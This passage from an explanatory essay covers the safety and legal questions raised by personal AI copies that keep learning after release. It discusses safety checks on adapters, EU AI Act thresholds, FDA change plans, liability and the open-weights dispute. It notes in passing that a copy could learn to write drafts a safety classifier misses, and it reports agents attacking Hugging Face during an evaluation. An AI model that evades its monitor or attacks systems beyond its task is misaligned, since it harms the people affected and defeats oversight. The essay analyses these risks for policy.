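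The Initiative proposes looking inside the copy as well. If researchers had identified the internal features that produce refusals, a program could check after every update whether those features were still there, and perhaps detect their loss before the copy's behaviour changed. Current methods aren't ready for this, since researchers developed them for models that stay fixed. Kaplan's readings of hidden states also changed a lot after harmless training, so such a check could raise many false alarms.

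**A local classifier** is a second, smaller model that reads requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. The vendor can update it without disrupting the adapter, which is a practical advantage over retraining the core. However, if the copy learns from which of its drafts get through, it will gradually learn to write drafts that the classifier misses. The training program should therefore ignore drafts the classifier has judged. A classifier is better at recognising instructions for a weapon than flattery, which may look like ordinary politeness.

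An expiry date would make an adapter stop working after a set period, such as 30 days, unless it passed a new test. On a vendor's phone, this would disable copies that had missed an update, but every copy would also expire if the vendor went out of business. People who run a copy at home so that it will outlive its provider would probably not accept that.

**Privacy-preserving reports** let a vendor estimate how many copies fail a test without learning whose they are. In one old method, each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether its copy failed, and on tails it flips again and reports "failed" or "passed" at random. The vendor can therefore learn little about any one person from a "failed" report. With a million phones, the vendor expects about 250,000 such reports even if every copy is fine, and chance alone shifts that number by around 430. If 1% of copies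 really fail, the vendor gets 5,000 extra reports, which is easy to see, but a 0.1% failure rate adds only 500, which the vendor could easily mistake for chance.

Secure aggregation, which adds up masked numbers as described earlier, would give an exact total instead. Either way, the vendor would learn that some copies are faulty but not which ones, so the phones themselves would have to restore the earlier adapters.

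### When does a modifier become a provider under EU law?

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers have to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the modification.

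As the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the Commission uses the one-third compute figure as an indicative criterion, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. In that case, according to Freshfields, another law firm, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

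The translator won't reach either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If her core has seven billion weights and she trains it every night on ten emails of 500 tokens, going through them eight times, she uses about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations a night and would take about 54,000 years to pass the lower threshold.

A company that trained such adapters for a million people would pass the threshold in 20 nights if all the adapters counted as one modification. The FAQ doesn't address this case. It would be odd to treat a million separate adapters for emails and tone as one new model, but also odd to let a company reshape a million people's assistants without any duties as a provider.

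The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any further training by that company, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the core model's maker also trains the translator's hosted adapter, the maker doesn't create a new model but has to keep the original model's documentation up to date. It is unclear how the company could do this for a million adapters that change every night.

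Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its guidelines on modifying models aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

These rules therefore leave most personal copies without a provider responsible for what the copies have learned. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both select models by their training compute. Wilf-Townsend thinks learning during use could make that approach unworkable, since there could be at least as many models as users. Regulating AI companies instead of models may not fill the gap, because much of the change would happen after a model had left the company's control. Goemans and colleagues add that company-based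 rules work poorly for open-weight models.

The AI Act also regulates systems by their use, whatever model they contain. An agency that used its assistant to rank freelance translators, for example, would probably be using a high-risk system. The Commission's draft guidance, as summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), extends "worker" beyond people with formal employment contracts. It also treats a system presented as suitable for almost anything as high-risk unless its provider excludes the high-risk uses. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

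### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators have already had to decide how to handle software that changes after approval. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans could learn to handle a new scanner, provided it still found a stated share of the tumours in a test set.

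The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

A plan for a personal assistant could permit changes to tone, vocabulary and stored facts. It could forbid updates that cause more than a small drop in refusals on a fixed set of harmful requests, and require the software to restore the last good adapter after any failure. This would make bounded updates a legal requirement, which is close to Wilf-Townsend's suggestion that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change.

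The test would have to be much larger than the ones researchers use now. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only falls of 11 to 23 percentage points. Detecting a two-point fall would take more than 1,000 requests, at least 30 times as many. A hosting company could run that many, and a phone might if it tested weekly. An open-weight copy has no manufacturer to carry out the plan unless its owner agrees to take on that role.

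### Who pays when a copy causes harm?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example in which a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, and a software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses it for so long, and in such a way, that it starts to discriminate illegally against clients, without the agent intending it. The agent's use caused the problem, but the agent probably knows the least about how to prevent it, and the developer, which knows the most, no longer controls the model.

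Today, the companies that know most about frontier models also determine what those models can do, so they are natural targets for regulation. If models learned during use, the companies that know most about them would no longer be the ones controlling what they can do. Wilf-Townsend doesn't settle who should be liable, but he sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law.

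In the Mint column, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal proposes dividing liability for learning models as the law did for household electricity. When homes first got electricity, bad wiring shocked people and burned down houses. The law eventually held the power company responsible only as far as the meter, and the household for everything beyond it. Similarly, a developer would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, but would then not be liable for what users taught the model. Whoever deployed a learning model would be strictly liable, meaning liable for any harm it caused, however careful they had been.

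Under strict liability, a client who lost money through a hospital's or law firm's copy wouldn't have to prove negligence, which would be very hard when the fault is in the weights. The rule suits large organisations, which can test their copies and buy insurance, much better than it suits the translator. She can't have an adapter inspected and certified as safe, as she could her wiring, and a large claim might exceed everything she owns.

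The two sides are also less separable than the comparison with a meter assumes, because an adapter's effect depends on the core it modifies. If an owner's copy was built on a fragile core like those of Bakman and colleagues, it could become unsafe even though the owner had done nothing unusual. The column does require developers to provide durable safeguards, so responsibility would depend largely on how a court decided whether a developer had done enough.

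Storing the update separately would at least give a court better evidence. An expert could give the core the same request with the adapter on and off. If the core discriminates by itself, the fault predates the agent's training. If only the combination discriminates, the agent's training contributed, although the core may also have been unusually fragile. Repeating the agent's training on another core could help tell these explanations apart.

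It seems fairer to hold each party liable for what it controls. A provider that trains and hosts the adapter can test it and undo a bad update, so it should answer for failing to do so. A phone vendor should answer for the limits it set and the patches it failed to send. Owners of open-weight copies would be mostly responsible for what they taught them, while the core model's developer would remain liable for faults it knew about and concealed. Victims would still go uncompensated when the person responsible is anonymous or has no money.

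### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the lack of control over open-weight models became a political issue. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. Fortune reported 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). CBS News later reported more than 70, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

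*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter on Microsoft's website, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. It lists "self-improving models" among the things an organisation could own, so its signatories regard copies that learn as an advantage. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they think bans are the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas many people can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards.

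Anthropic didn't sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and control. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. But he also thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them.

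Amodei disputes that openness necessarily favours safeguards or defenders. In biology, for example, he says an attacker with a capable model might produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the rule would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective.

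The letter's argument about inspection is strong for a popular core because thousands of people can examine the same file, including for faults they couldn't find just by asking the model questions. The argument is much weaker for a personal copy because the owner may be the only person who ever sees it. Finding a flaw in the core also doesn't repair the copies people have already made.

The tests Amodei proposes would reveal little about copies that keep learning, unless testers also trained the core as owners might. His proposal allows for this, since he wants testing to establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

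The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a leading AI company, while staff are testing a new model or when the few outsiders with access make a mistake. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, which partly supports his view. But one incident is weak evidence about the harm that many untraceable copies could do over several years.

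### Who will release models that learn without limits?

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly offer agents whose updates are both unbounded and unreadable. Readable notes may be good enough for most office work, in which case companies would have little reason to take the risk. But the essay expects that once learning agents are common, open-source developers will release unbounded ones. If these are much more capable, companies might do the same to avoid losing customers.

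Otherwise, companies might keep their unbounded learners for internal use on the hardest problems, such as cancer research, and share them only with trusted partners. The public would get frequent snapshots, each frozen and tested before release. The essay leaves open how likely this is.

Some of what the forecast describes already exists in weaker form. Cursor releases a tested snapshot of its coding model every few hours. Anyone can use Tether's software or Panza to train an open model on their own data, with no outside limit on how far it drifts. However, these systems learn tone and narrow tasks, not whole professions. Kimi K3, an open model that comes close to the leading closed ones, makes the competitive pressure more plausible.

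If the forecast is right, the fastest-changing models will be in companies' internal systems and on private computers, the places hardest for outsiders to inspect. A company can at least monitor and stop its own agents, and a regulator could require it to report what it finds. On private computers, monitoring would depend on the owner's consent.
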